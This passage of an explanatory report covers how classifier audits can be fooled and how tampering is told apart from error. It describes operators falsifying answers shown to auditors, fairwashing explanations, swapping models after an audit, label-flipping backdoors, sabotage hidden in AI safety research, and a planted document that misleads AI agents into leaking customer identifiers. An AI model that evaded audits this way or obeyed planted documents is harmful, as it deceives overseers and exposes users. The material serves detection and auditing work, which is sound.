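Researchers tested the method on models that predict employment from US census data and models that recognise attributes in celebrity photos. To falsify the answers, they applied four standard techniques for making a model fairer, but only to the answers the auditor would see. The simulated operators could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points.

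How large a gap an operator could hide depended on the difficulty of the task. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues set the auditor's threshold at the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained. For the easy task of recognising smiles, the gap an operator could hide shrank to zero as the audit set grew from 100 to 5,000 examples. In the other three tests, an operator could still hide some of the gap however large the audit set was.

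Hard tasks leave an operator room to falsify answers. Suppose honest models for some task have error rates between 10% and 20%, and the auditor flags anything above 20%. An operator whose model has a 12% error rate can then falsify 8% of the answers without exceeding the threshold. If the two groups are the same size, that is enough to reduce the apparent parity gap by 16 percentage points. Lowering the threshold would leave less room for falsification, but the auditor would start to flag honest operators whose models are inaccurate.

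### Hiding a gap in recall

Most research on falsified audits deals with demographic parity. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call it the easiest metric to manipulate because it depends only on the classifier's answers, so the operator doesn't need to know which answers are correct. To hide a gap in recall, the operator has to find members of the class that the classifier missed. If the operator knows which inputs come from the auditor, its employees can examine them by hand.

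Godinot and colleagues show that their formulas also apply to recall if the auditor counts only the true members of the class. Hiding a gap in recall therefore takes fewer changed answers than hiding an equal gap in parity. Suppose an audit set contains 200 messages to customers of each of two banks, and 20 of each bank's messages are phishing. Changing one answer moves a bank's recall by 5 points, so the operator can hide an excess of 10 points with two changes. Hiding the same excess in parity would take 20.

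The test based on the auditor's own labels doesn't work as well for recall. To raise recall for one bank, the operator reports that the filter caught phishing messages that it missed. These false reports match the auditor's labels, so they make the filter look more accurate. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that, for parity, their test has no chance of detecting the falsification if the auditor's labels show no gap. The labels can never show a gap in recall, because a classifier that matched them perfectly would have 100% recall for every group.

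An auditor measuring recall should therefore compare the official answers with the live service's. For a mail filter, the auditor could send test phishing messages to ordinary-looking accounts and check which folder they reach.

### Explanations that make a classifier look fair

An operator may offer the auditor an explanation of the classifier instead of more access. The explanation is often a simpler model, such as a short list of rules, meant to imitate the classifier's decisions. A dishonest operator can choose an explanation that looks fairer than the classifier, which is called fairwashing.

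*Washing the Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) proposed a test for this called FRAUD-Detect. It compares the explanation's fidelity, which is how often the explanation agrees with the classifier, between subpopulations. Suppose a loan classifier approves 60% of men and 40% of women, while the explanation approves 59% of men and 57% of women. The explanation must disagree with the classifier about at least 17% of the women but might disagree about only 1% of the men, and that difference in fidelity is a warning sign.

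A gap in how well an explanation fits each group isn't proof of manipulation, because an honest explanation can also fit one group better than another. An operator could hide the gap by spreading the disagreements more evenly across groups. For example, an explanation that approves 51% of men and 49% of women could disagree with the classifier about 9% of each group. The auditor would then have to look at the direction of the disagreements, because the explanation rejects men whom the classifier approved and approves women whom the classifier rejected.

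Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out a deeper weakness. The auditor compares the explanation with answers from the operator's own model, so the operator knows everything the test will use and can prepare an explanation that passes. The operator can also falsify those answers to match the explanation perfectly.

### What an operator can change after passing

An operator could also answer every question honestly, pass the audit and then deploy a different classifier. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how far the demographic parity gap could rise if the new classifier had to give the same answers as before only on the audited inputs. The operator can always achieve a rise of at least

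(*N* − *B*) / *s*

or zero, if that is larger. *B* is the number of people in the audit set and *s* is the size of the larger group. *N* counts everyone whose answer the operator could change to widen the gap, which means people in the favoured group whom the classifier rejects and people in the other group whom it approves.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the certified classifier approves 500 men and 450 women, a gap of 5 points. The operator could widen the gap by approving the 500 rejected men and rejecting the 450 approved women, so *N* is 950. If the auditor tests 200 people, the gap can rise by (950 − 200) / 1,000, or 75 points, to 80 points. This assumes that the auditor chose the best 200 people to test. If the auditor must test equal numbers of men and women, and the sample must show the original gap to within 5 points, Verma and colleagues' formula for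 that case gives a possible rise of 84 points.

These numbers hold only if the operator can deploy a model that can give any answer to any input outside the audit set. A lookup table could do this, but ordinary models apply similar rules to similar people, so fixing the answers for some people also constrains the answers for others. When Verma and colleagues searched for the most biased ordinary model that still matched the audited answers, the gap rose by much less than the bound. For logistic regression on the COMPAS data, the rise was very small once the audit set had more than about 50 people.

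The bound also applies only to a single audit. A classifier with an 80-point gap would fail as soon as the auditor drew a fresh sample, so the result mainly supports repeating audits after deployment.

Verma and colleagues prove the bound only for parity, but similar reasoning applies to recall. If a filter catches 900 of 1,000 known phishing messages, the auditor might test 200 of those 900. An operator free to replace the filter with any other classifier could choose one that still catches those 200 but misses the other 700, so recall would fall from 90% to 20% without changing any audited answer.

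### Audits of models that are updated

Most changes after an audit are routine, and a rule against changing the model would be impractical. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes that the auditor examine possible updates in advance. The operator supplies examples labelled by the current model and says what type of model it plans to use next, such as a random forest in place of logistic regression. The auditor then searches for models of the new type that have the same demographic parity gap as the current model.

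In tests with 1,000 labelled examples, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 points on student records. Ajarra and Basu also prove that the number of examples needed depends on how flexible the new type of model is. If models of that type can fit any labels on any number of inputs, no amount of data is enough. This fits with the result of Verma and colleagues, whose auditor can't control an unrestricted operator.

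The method helps an honest operator plan an update that keeps the gap the same, but the auditor has to trust the operator to describe the new type of model truthfully and to deploy one of the approved models.

An update can leave the parity gap unchanged and still change recall or false positive rates. Suppose a mail filter sends 5% of each party's mail to spam, both before and after an update. If the update makes it divert wanted mail from one party and real spam from the other, the parity gap is still zero but the gap in false positive rates has grown. Ajarra and Basu extend their framework to overall prediction error, but that can also stay the same when the error on a single class changes. An auditor who cares about recall should measure it again after every update.

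### Detecting an altered or swapped model

An auditor may first want to know whether the model has changed. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) showed in *TamperNN* how to test this with black-box access. Before deployment, the model's owner chooses a set of inputs called markers, records the model's outputs for them and keeps both secret, then submits the markers again later. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, any different output means that something has changed.

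The choice of markers matters a great deal because most changes to a model move the boundaries between its classes only slightly, and typical inputs are too far from a boundary for their labels to change. Le Merrer and Trédan tried three kinds of more sensitive marker. The first was random noise, whose labels attackers have no reason to keep stable. The second was ordinary images whose labels changed when the researchers slightly altered the model's weights at random. The third was images they had modified just enough to cross a boundary.

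In a test on a digit classifier with a backdoor, whose accuracy had fallen by less than 0.6 points, about 5% of ordinary test images changed label, compared with about 45% of the noise markers. If markers change independently, ten ordinary images would reveal the alteration about 42% of the time, while ten noise images would reveal it more than 99% of the time. The owner doesn't need to know the backdoor's trigger, so noise markers can work where a confusion matrix shows almost nothing.

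However, the markers can't reveal a backdoor that a supplier planted before the owner recorded the answers, or the cryptographic backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described. They can also miss very small changes. In one test, 100 markers failed to detect a change that lowered accuracy by 0.02 points.

A changed marker also doesn't indicate who changed the model or why. Le Merrer and Trédan treat compression and retraining as attacks if the owner didn't authorise them. The markers respond to both, so an auditor would get the same alarm from a routine update as from deliberate manipulation.

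The method is weaker when the operator is the suspect. An operator who kept a copy of the original model could use it to process the markers and use the altered model for everyone else's inputs. Random-noise markers would be easy to recognise because ordinary users don't submit random noise. Slightly modified images would be harder to recognise, and in most of the tests they were also the most sensitive markers.

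More recent tests look for substitution in language models sold as online services. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) compared text from 31 commercial services with text from the published weights of the models those services claimed to run, and found a statistical difference for 11 of them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on output text have trouble detecting subtle substitutions, such as a compressed version of the same model.

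### When internals help more than extra queries

If the model's answers alone aren't enough, the auditor can ask to see more of the model or submit more queries. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, compared the value of these options. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model each network had access to, how many queries it could make, and the network's own size.

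In one task, the auditor had to estimate the demographic parity gap of small classifiers trained on synthetic data. For all but the smallest auditor networks, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 points, whereas access to the model's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the information needed to estimate it.

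In the other task with small classifiers, the auditor had to detect false answers. For each input, the simulated operator reported either the model's real response or its response to a similar input in the opposite class. Goyal and colleagues measured how often the auditor rated a falsified response as more suspicious than an honest one, where guessing would give 50%.

An auditor who saw only the predicted class stayed at about 50%, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the network, because a "yes" that belongs to another input looks the same as a genuine one. Seeing the raw score behind the prediction added 8 points on average. The model's last hidden layer, a set of intermediate values close to the output, added 6 more. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added another 5, probably because it retains more information about the input. Extra queries helped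 only when the auditor could see more than the prediction, and the benefit levelled off at about 100 queries per model.

This is consistent with the results on check questions. The simulated auditor had no independent record of how the model answered any input. A real auditor with such a record can catch a false answer with only black-box access. Access to internals is most valuable when the auditor can't query the service as an ordinary user. More queries through the official interface help measure a gap precisely only if the operator returns the model's real answers.

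A detector trained on one type of deception may also fail on another. In a third task from Goyal and colleagues, the auditor had to recognise lies told by large language models. With full access and the most data, it scored 99% on the type of lie it had trained on but averaged 67% on new types.

The study of false answers covered only one kind, in which the operator sends back a real response to the wrong input. The first hidden layer can expose this because its values don't fit the input the auditor submitted. An operator could instead run a second, fairer model on the auditor's actual inputs. That model's internal values would all be genuine and consistent, so the auditor would need other evidence, such as signed weights, to establish that customers were using the same model.

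## What evidence separates tampering from ordinary error?

For each new piece of evidence, the auditor should ask how much more probable it is under tampering than under ordinary error.

### Likelihood ratios and base rates

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence under tampering / probability of the evidence without tampering

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence doesn't help. A ratio of 20 multiplies the odds of tampering by 20, whatever they were before:

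odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose 1 in 1,000 updates to a mail filter involves tampering, and a screen flags 80% of the tampered updates and 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 updates, the screen would flag 80 of the 100 tampered ones and 999 of the 99,900 others. A flagged update would have only a 7% chance (80 in 1,079) of involving tampering, even though the screen is 80 times as likely to flag a tampered update as an untampered one.

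The auditor might also find that someone deleted the update's change log. If this happens in 40% of tampering cases and 2% of other cases (also assumed), the likelihood ratio is 20 and the probability of tampering rises to about 62%. If the log is intact, the ratio is 0.60/0.98, or about 0.6, and the probability falls to just under 5%.

These results depend heavily on the first assumption, which is also the hardest to check.

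| Assumed share of updates tampered with | Probability after the flag | Probability after the flag and the deleted log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 94% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 62% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 14% |

The 1% false alarm rate is probably too low as well, because a screen detects real gaps and ordinary errors cause them too. If 5% of honest updates damage a class by accident and the screen flags 80% of those, it flags about 5% of all honest updates. If 1 in 1,000 updates involves tampering, the probability of tampering is then 1.6% after the flag and 24% after the deleted log. An auditor who treats the screen's significance level as the false alarm rate for tampering will therefore overstate the evidence for tampering.

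Multiplying ratios also requires each piece of evidence to add something new. A fall in phishing recall and a rise in complaints about phishing come from the same missed messages, so the auditor shouldn't count them as separate evidence.

### What suspected medical murders teach about coincidence

Courts face a similar problem when an unusual number of patients die in the care of one nurse or doctor. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, examined such cases for the Royal Statistical Society. The court in these cases must decide whether there was a murder as well as who committed it, whereas in most murder trials it already knows there was a murder.

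Green and colleagues put the prior odds that a particular practitioner is a serial killer at around one in millions. With a base rate that low, chance may still be the more likely explanation for a cluster of deaths, even if the cluster is a million times more probable under murder than under chance. A p-value doesn't account for the base rate, so treating even a tiny one as the probability that the suspect is innocent is a mistake, known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

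In 1988, the US nurse Jane Bolding stood trial after 57 cardiac arrests occurred while she was the primary nurse on duty. No other nurse had more than five in a comparable period. An epidemiologist testified that the probability of this happening by chance was about 1 in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her because the figures showed that she was present but did not connect her to a criminal act.

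A Dutch court convicted another nurse, Lucia de Berk, in 2003 after hearing a probability of 1 in 342 million. The witness had multiplied p-values from three hospitals, which can make ordinary results look extraordinary. For example, 20 unremarkable p-values of 0.5 multiply to about one in a million. Other statisticians later argued that the true probability could be as high as 1 in 25, and a court acquitted de Berk in 2010. An auditor who multiplied the p-values from 12 monthly tests would make the same mistake.

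Suspicious patterns can also have innocent causes other than chance. When deaths rose on an English neonatal ward, a statistician identified when the increase began, and a doctor recognised that date as the one when the milk formula supplier changed. At de Berk's hospital, managers had moved babies with genetic defects from intensive care to her ward at about the time she qualified for harder tasks. Similarly, an operator's most trusted engineer may have the most failures because they handle the riskiest updates.

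Suspicion can also distort the counts. Suppose a suspected engineer and their colleagues each made 200 updates, and a neutral reviewer would find 23 doubtful ones in each set. A reviewer who decides seven unclear cases against the suspect and seven in the colleagues' favour will report 30 against 16, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. To prevent this, Green and colleagues recommend blinding, in which specialists judge each case without knowing whether the suspect was involved. They also recommend an advisory panel independent of the institution, because managers may find it easier to blame an individual than their own decisions. The Royal Statistical Society urges all parties in such cases to consult professional statisticians.

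### Four statistical signs and their innocent rivals

Bugs, new training data and compression can also cause a sudden break at an update, so the date alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for tampering. It still shortens the list of possible causes, as it did with the milk formula. A break between updates is more informative because the weights shouldn't change then. The auditor can check for an edited threshold or blocklist, a problem with a supplier's data or a change in the incoming mail.

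A second sign is a class whose errors nearly all go to one wrong label, especially one that honest models rarely confuse with the true one. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, trained image classifiers on correct labels and tested them on images carrying an attacker's trigger. The classifiers labelled 6.1% of the dogs as cats but only 0.1% of the trucks as deer. A 6% rate would therefore be normal for dogs labelled as cats but unusual for trucks labelled as deer. Even an unusual rate could come from a labelling bug rather than tampering.

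Recall below chance suggests that the classifier has learned to recognise the class but gives it the wrong label. The false positive rate is a better baseline for chance than the recall expected from guessing evenly among the labels. With three labels, even guessing would give 33% recall, but a filter that ignores a rare class will have 0% recall without any tampering. A filter that can't recognise phishing at all will apply the phishing label equally often to phishing and to other mail. If it applies the label less often to phishing, it is detecting a real difference between the two but using it the wrong way.

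The fourth sign is that the gap benefits someone. Almost any gap does, so an investigator who looks for a beneficiary after finding the gap will usually find one. If 90% of tampering cases and 30% of accidents would leave a plausible beneficiary, the likelihood ratio is only 3. The sign is stronger if the auditor named the beneficiary before testing, and stronger still if that person had access to the system, since someone who could not have changed the classifier is a poor suspect.

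### How a swapped label file reproduces three of the signs

A single clerical mistake can produce the first three signs together. Suppose a contractor labels mail in batches and delivers one label file per batch. An engineer accidentally swaps the files for a batch of newsletters and a batch of phishing, and the retrained filter learns both sets of wrong labels. This table shows a hypothetical result on an audit set of 10,000 messages.

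| True class | Labelled ordinary | Labelled spam | Labelled phishing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: newsletters | 12 | 8 | 280 | 300 |
| Ordinary: all other | 7,210 | 162 | 28 | 7,400 |
| Spam | 160 | 1,800 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Phishing | 284 | 10 | 6 | 300 |

After an update, the filter's phishing recall fell from 90% to 2%, and 284 of the 294 missed messages received the same wrong label. The filter now labels 3.6% of other mail as phishing, a higher rate than for phishing messages themselves. Recall for ordinary mail fell by less than four points, so the damage appears to be limited to the phishing class.

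The mislabeled newsletters are the best evidence that the error was accidental. Someone who wanted phishing to reach inboxes would have no need to mislabel newsletters, which would only attract complaints. An auditor who looked only at the three main classes could miss this evidence. It isn't conclusive, because a careful attacker might swap two whole files so that the tampering could be passed off as a mistake.

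If an attacker and a careless engineer would produce the same training file, the classifiers trained on it will differ only by the usual variation between training runs. Any result from testing the classifier is then equally likely under either explanation (a likelihood ratio of 1), however many messages the auditor submits or however closely they study the weights. Only evidence about how the file came to be wrong can distinguish tampering from error.

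### Signatures, logs and settings

If the weights on the live service don't match the version that the operator digitally signed, they changed after approval. The cause may be innocent, such as an engineer compressing the model after signing it. A valid signature rules out later changes to the file, but not poisoned training data or tampering by a dishonest key holder.

The account named in an access log doesn't prove who made a change, since colleagues share passwords and automated jobs run under someone's name. Administrators may also be able to edit the logs, so an operator should keep a copy that potential suspects cannot change.

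Altered records can be stronger evidence than the original performance gap. Patients of the English doctor Harold Shipman died at an unusually high rate, but the first police investigation in 1998 found too little evidence to charge him. According to Green and colleagues, police later found altered wills and evidence that he had given lethal doses to healthy patients, then changed their medical records to make them look ill. People rarely have a reason to falsify records after an honest mistake. But systems routinely delete old logs, so an auditor who finds a missing entry should check whether others from the same period are also missing.

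Thresholds and blocklists are easier to investigate than weights because the auditor can restore the old setting and run the same messages again. If phishing recall returns to 90%, the setting caused the gap. The change request, the approval and any test results may show why someone made the change. A blocklist entry may come from an outside supplier, as in the Gmail dispute, in which case the auditor also needs the supplier's records.

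To show intent, an auditor has to establish what the person knew. Suppose an engineer raised the phishing threshold to reduce complaints about lost mail. If nobody had tested phishing recall, the drop in recall could be an accident. If the engineer had seen a test showing that recall would fall to 10% and removed it from the approval request, an accident is much less likely. Restoring a harmful setting after a colleague has corrected it would also be hard to explain as a mistake.

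### Retraining and checking the labels

If the change is in the weights, the auditor can train reference models on the documented data. If these models show the same gap, the data may be the cause, and the auditor should check the labels.

Dey and Islam show that the method of checking matters a great deal. They studied an attack that plants a backdoor by changing labels but not images. With 1,500 of 50,000 labels changed, the classifier labeled 99.7% of trucks carrying the trigger as deer, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by about three percentage points. To find the changed labels, they compared each image with its 20 most similar images and counted how many had a different label.

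Whether two images count as similar depends on the numerical features a model extracts from them. Dey and Islam measured how often the check ranked a changed label as more suspicious than a correct one, where guessing would score 50%. In their test with dogs and cats, the check scored 54.6% with features from the poisoned model, which had learned to treat the false labels as correct. It scored 96.7% with features from a public model that had never seen the labels. An auditor should therefore avoid using the suspect model to judge its own training data.

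Finding most of the changed labels doesn't guarantee a safe model. In the truck test, deleting the 6% of examples that looked most suspicious made the attack much less effective. An older method deleted 20% of every class, but the resulting model was less accurate and the attack succeeded more often. For the three other pairs of classes, though, about a quarter of the attack's effect remained after the new method was applied. Dey and Islam also found that, past a certain point, removing more of the changed labels did not further reduce the attack's success. If a gap persists after the auditor deletes the suspicious examples, those examples may still have contributed to it.

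If the gap disappears, the auditor still needs to retrain the model several times with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed from each class. Deleting any data can change a model, and these runs show how much the gap would change anyway.

These checks detect wrong labels but don't show whether someone changed them deliberately or by accident. The pattern of the errors may not show this either. In the truck attack, only 1,297 of the 1,500 changed labels were on trucks, and only 1,209 were changed to "deer". An investigator who expected every deliberate change to follow one pattern could mistake the rest for ordinary errors.

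### Tracing a failure to its training examples

Poison tracing works backward from a wrong answer to find the training examples that caused it. An auditor who finds a class-level gap has many wrong answers to start from. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes two established methods. Poison Forensics repeatedly groups the training data into clusters and discards those that don't account for the error. GAS estimates how much each example influenced the wrong answer. Both performed worse when the classes were unbalanced, a serious drawback when the damaged class is rare.

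Newer tracing methods have done very well on planted backdoors. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes a test in which 1% of the training images carried a small patterned square as the trigger. The new method found nearly all the relevant examples, while influence-based methods did poorly. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports a similar contrast for language models trained on 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned. Tracing based on the model's internal representations reached almost 100% precision, but methods using only gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so alike. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) extends tracing to models that complete computer code.

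The tests on language models may not carry over to classifiers, and the researchers already knew the backdoor was there. A method that ranks training examples by their contribution to an error will rank some example first even when the error is ordinary. The auditor should therefore run the same method on errors from a class with no suspicious performance gap, to see what a normal ranking looks like.

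The next step is to find out where the top-ranked examples came from. If one contributor supplied 2% of the training data but 60% of the traced examples, the auditor has probably found the source of the damage. But that contributor could simply have been careless or passed on bad data from someone else.

### How well people recognise sabotage in a full record

Even investigators with very detailed records may struggle to tell sabotage from mistakes. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had one researcher carry out ten projects honestly and then produce 12 sabotaged versions. The honest projects could contain genuine errors. Twenty-five people carried out 104 audits of 90 minutes each, with logs of file changes and commands, AI assistance and the ability to rerun experiments. They knew that about half the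 projects were sabotaged.

The auditors rated sabotage as at least 50% likely in 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged projects (55%) and 17 of 49 audits of honest ones (35%). They were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to suspect a sabotaged project as an honest one. In the mail filter example, evidence of this strength would raise the probability of tampering after a flag from 7% to only about 11%. If 1% of projects involved sabotage, only 1.6% of the projects the auditors suspected would be sabotaged.

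When one audit of a sabotaged project and one of an honest project were picked at random, the human auditors had rated the sabotaged project more suspicious 59% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. The best AI system did so 74% of the time without running any experiments, though its advantage over the human auditors was also uncertain.

These rates shouldn't be applied directly to classifiers. The auditors were judging open-ended research, where a poor experimental design can be either sabotage or bad judgement. Also, one person produced all the sabotage. An auditor investigating a class-level gap has a specific failure to explain and can test each suspected cause. But the result is still a good reason not to rely on an investigator's general impression that a log looks suspicious.

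### When an automated tool blames the wrong component

Automated attribution can fail even more badly. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built a system in which three AI agents wrote business reports using a shared store of documents. They planted a false policy document that led the agents to include prohibited identifiers, such as customer numbers. They then tested three methods for finding the cause on 64 of the resulting failures.

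A planted document caused each of the 64 failures in this test. One method attributed all of them to the model, another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the document store, and the third labelled every case ambiguous. The methods had been right 53.5% of the time on natural failures. The test shows a bias towards attributing failures to the model, but it can't provide a likelihood ratio for tampering, because a method that always chose the document store would have scored 100%.

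Ahad and colleagues also prove that a poisoned document store and a faulty model can produce identical session logs, so studying the logs more closely won't always help. When they do, the evidence is equally probable under both explanations, as it was with the swapped label file.

Removing documents one at a time and rerunning the system worked much better. This test identified the planted document in 21 of 24 cases where the failure could be reproduced, and it raised no false alarms in 14 harmless cases. With so few harmless cases, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 19%, which would give a likelihood ratio of about 5.

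The test works well for thresholds, rules and weight files, which an auditor can restore one at a time. It is harder to apply to training data because every removal requires retraining. The test identifies a cause but does not show intent. Removing the policy document would have fixed the reports just as well if an employee had written it by mistake.

The experiment also showed how easily a record of origin can be lost. An existing defence marked outside documents as untrusted but lost the mark between sessions in 101 of 110 tests. Storing the mark with the document blocked 107 of the 110 attacks. An operator collecting training data should similarly store each example's source with the example, so that the record survives when someone merges or copies the files.

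### Gross disparities in discrimination law

US discrimination law gives statistics a larger role in proving intent. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the government accused a school district near St. Louis of purposefully treating Black teachers less favourably. The Supreme Court wrote that gross statistical disparities alone may "in a proper case" amount to prima facie proof, which is enough to win unless the employer rebuts it. To judge the size of a disparity, the Court used a rule from *Castaneda v. Partida*, a grand jury selection case from earlier that year. Under that rule, chance is a doubtful explanation if the result in a large sample differs from the expected value by more than "two or three standard deviations".

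The outcome depended on the comparison group. Of the 405 teachers Hazelwood had hired over two years, 15 were Black. In the city and county of St. Louis together, 15.4% of teachers were Black, so the expected number was 62, more than six standard deviations above the actual figure. Without the city, which tried to maintain a teaching staff that was 50% Black, the share was 5.7% and the expected number was 23, less than two standard deviations above the actual figure. The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial court to decide which comparison was right. Justice Stevens dissented, pointing out that a third of Hazelwood's new teachers lived in the city and that the district had offered almost no evidence in its defence.

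The Court also wanted the analysis to cover hiring since March 1972, when the law began to apply to public employers, because the existing staff reflected older decisions. Similarly, an auditor who suspects one update should measure how much the gap changed at that update, because the total gap may be much older.

The "two or three standard deviations" rule is less useful for classifiers than for hiring. The Court assumed that fair hiring will eventually produce a staff that roughly resembles the pool of qualified people. But honest training doesn't normally give every class the same recall, so a gap six standard deviations from zero may be ordinary.

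Once an auditor has found a gap that honest training rarely produces, the operator should have to explain it, because the operator holds the records. But failing to explain the gap doesn't prove tampering. When judges asked the nurse Lucia de Berk why so many of her patients had died, she could offer no explanation that helped her case, yet independent experts later found several possible reasons.

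The standard of proof also matters. In Hazelwood, the government had to show that deliberate discrimination was more likely than not. The 62% in the mail filter example would just meet that standard if its inputs were real, but would be far too low for a criminal conviction.

### From a flag to a finding

An investigation should start with the evidence that is easiest to lose and leave the question of intent until the auditor knows what changed.

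1. Preserve the evidence. Copy the weights, settings, training data and logs before telling anyone who could alter them, and record a cryptographic fingerprint of each file.
2. Confirm the gap on fresh inputs sent through the live service. Have people label these inputs without knowing which answers are in dispute.
3. Write down the possible causes, including ordinary ones, and what each would predict. Ask someone outside the operator to add to the list before anyone examines a suspect's work.
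4. Date the break by testing saved versions. Testing the middle version first and halving the range each time will find the change among 64 updates in about six tests, if the gap appeared once and then remained.
5. Restore one component at a time, including the preprocessing code and the file that matches output numbers to class names. If no single change closes the gap, try combinations.
6. If the weights are responsible, retrain from the documented data. Then check the labels with an independent model, trace the errors to training examples and identify where those examples came from.
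7. Identify who made the change, who approved it and what they knew about its effects. Look for the same mistake in places where it would have helped nobody, since a faulty script will often damage unrelated classes too.
8. Give the operator and any accused person the evidence and a chance to respond. Test their explanation in the same way as the auditor's own.
9. Report the strongest conclusion that the evidence supports. The auditor may be able to show only that a gap exists, or that a particular change caused it, or that someone made the change without permission. A finding of tampering also requires evidence that the person meant to alter the results, and the report should state the assumed base rate and the main innocent explanation that remains.
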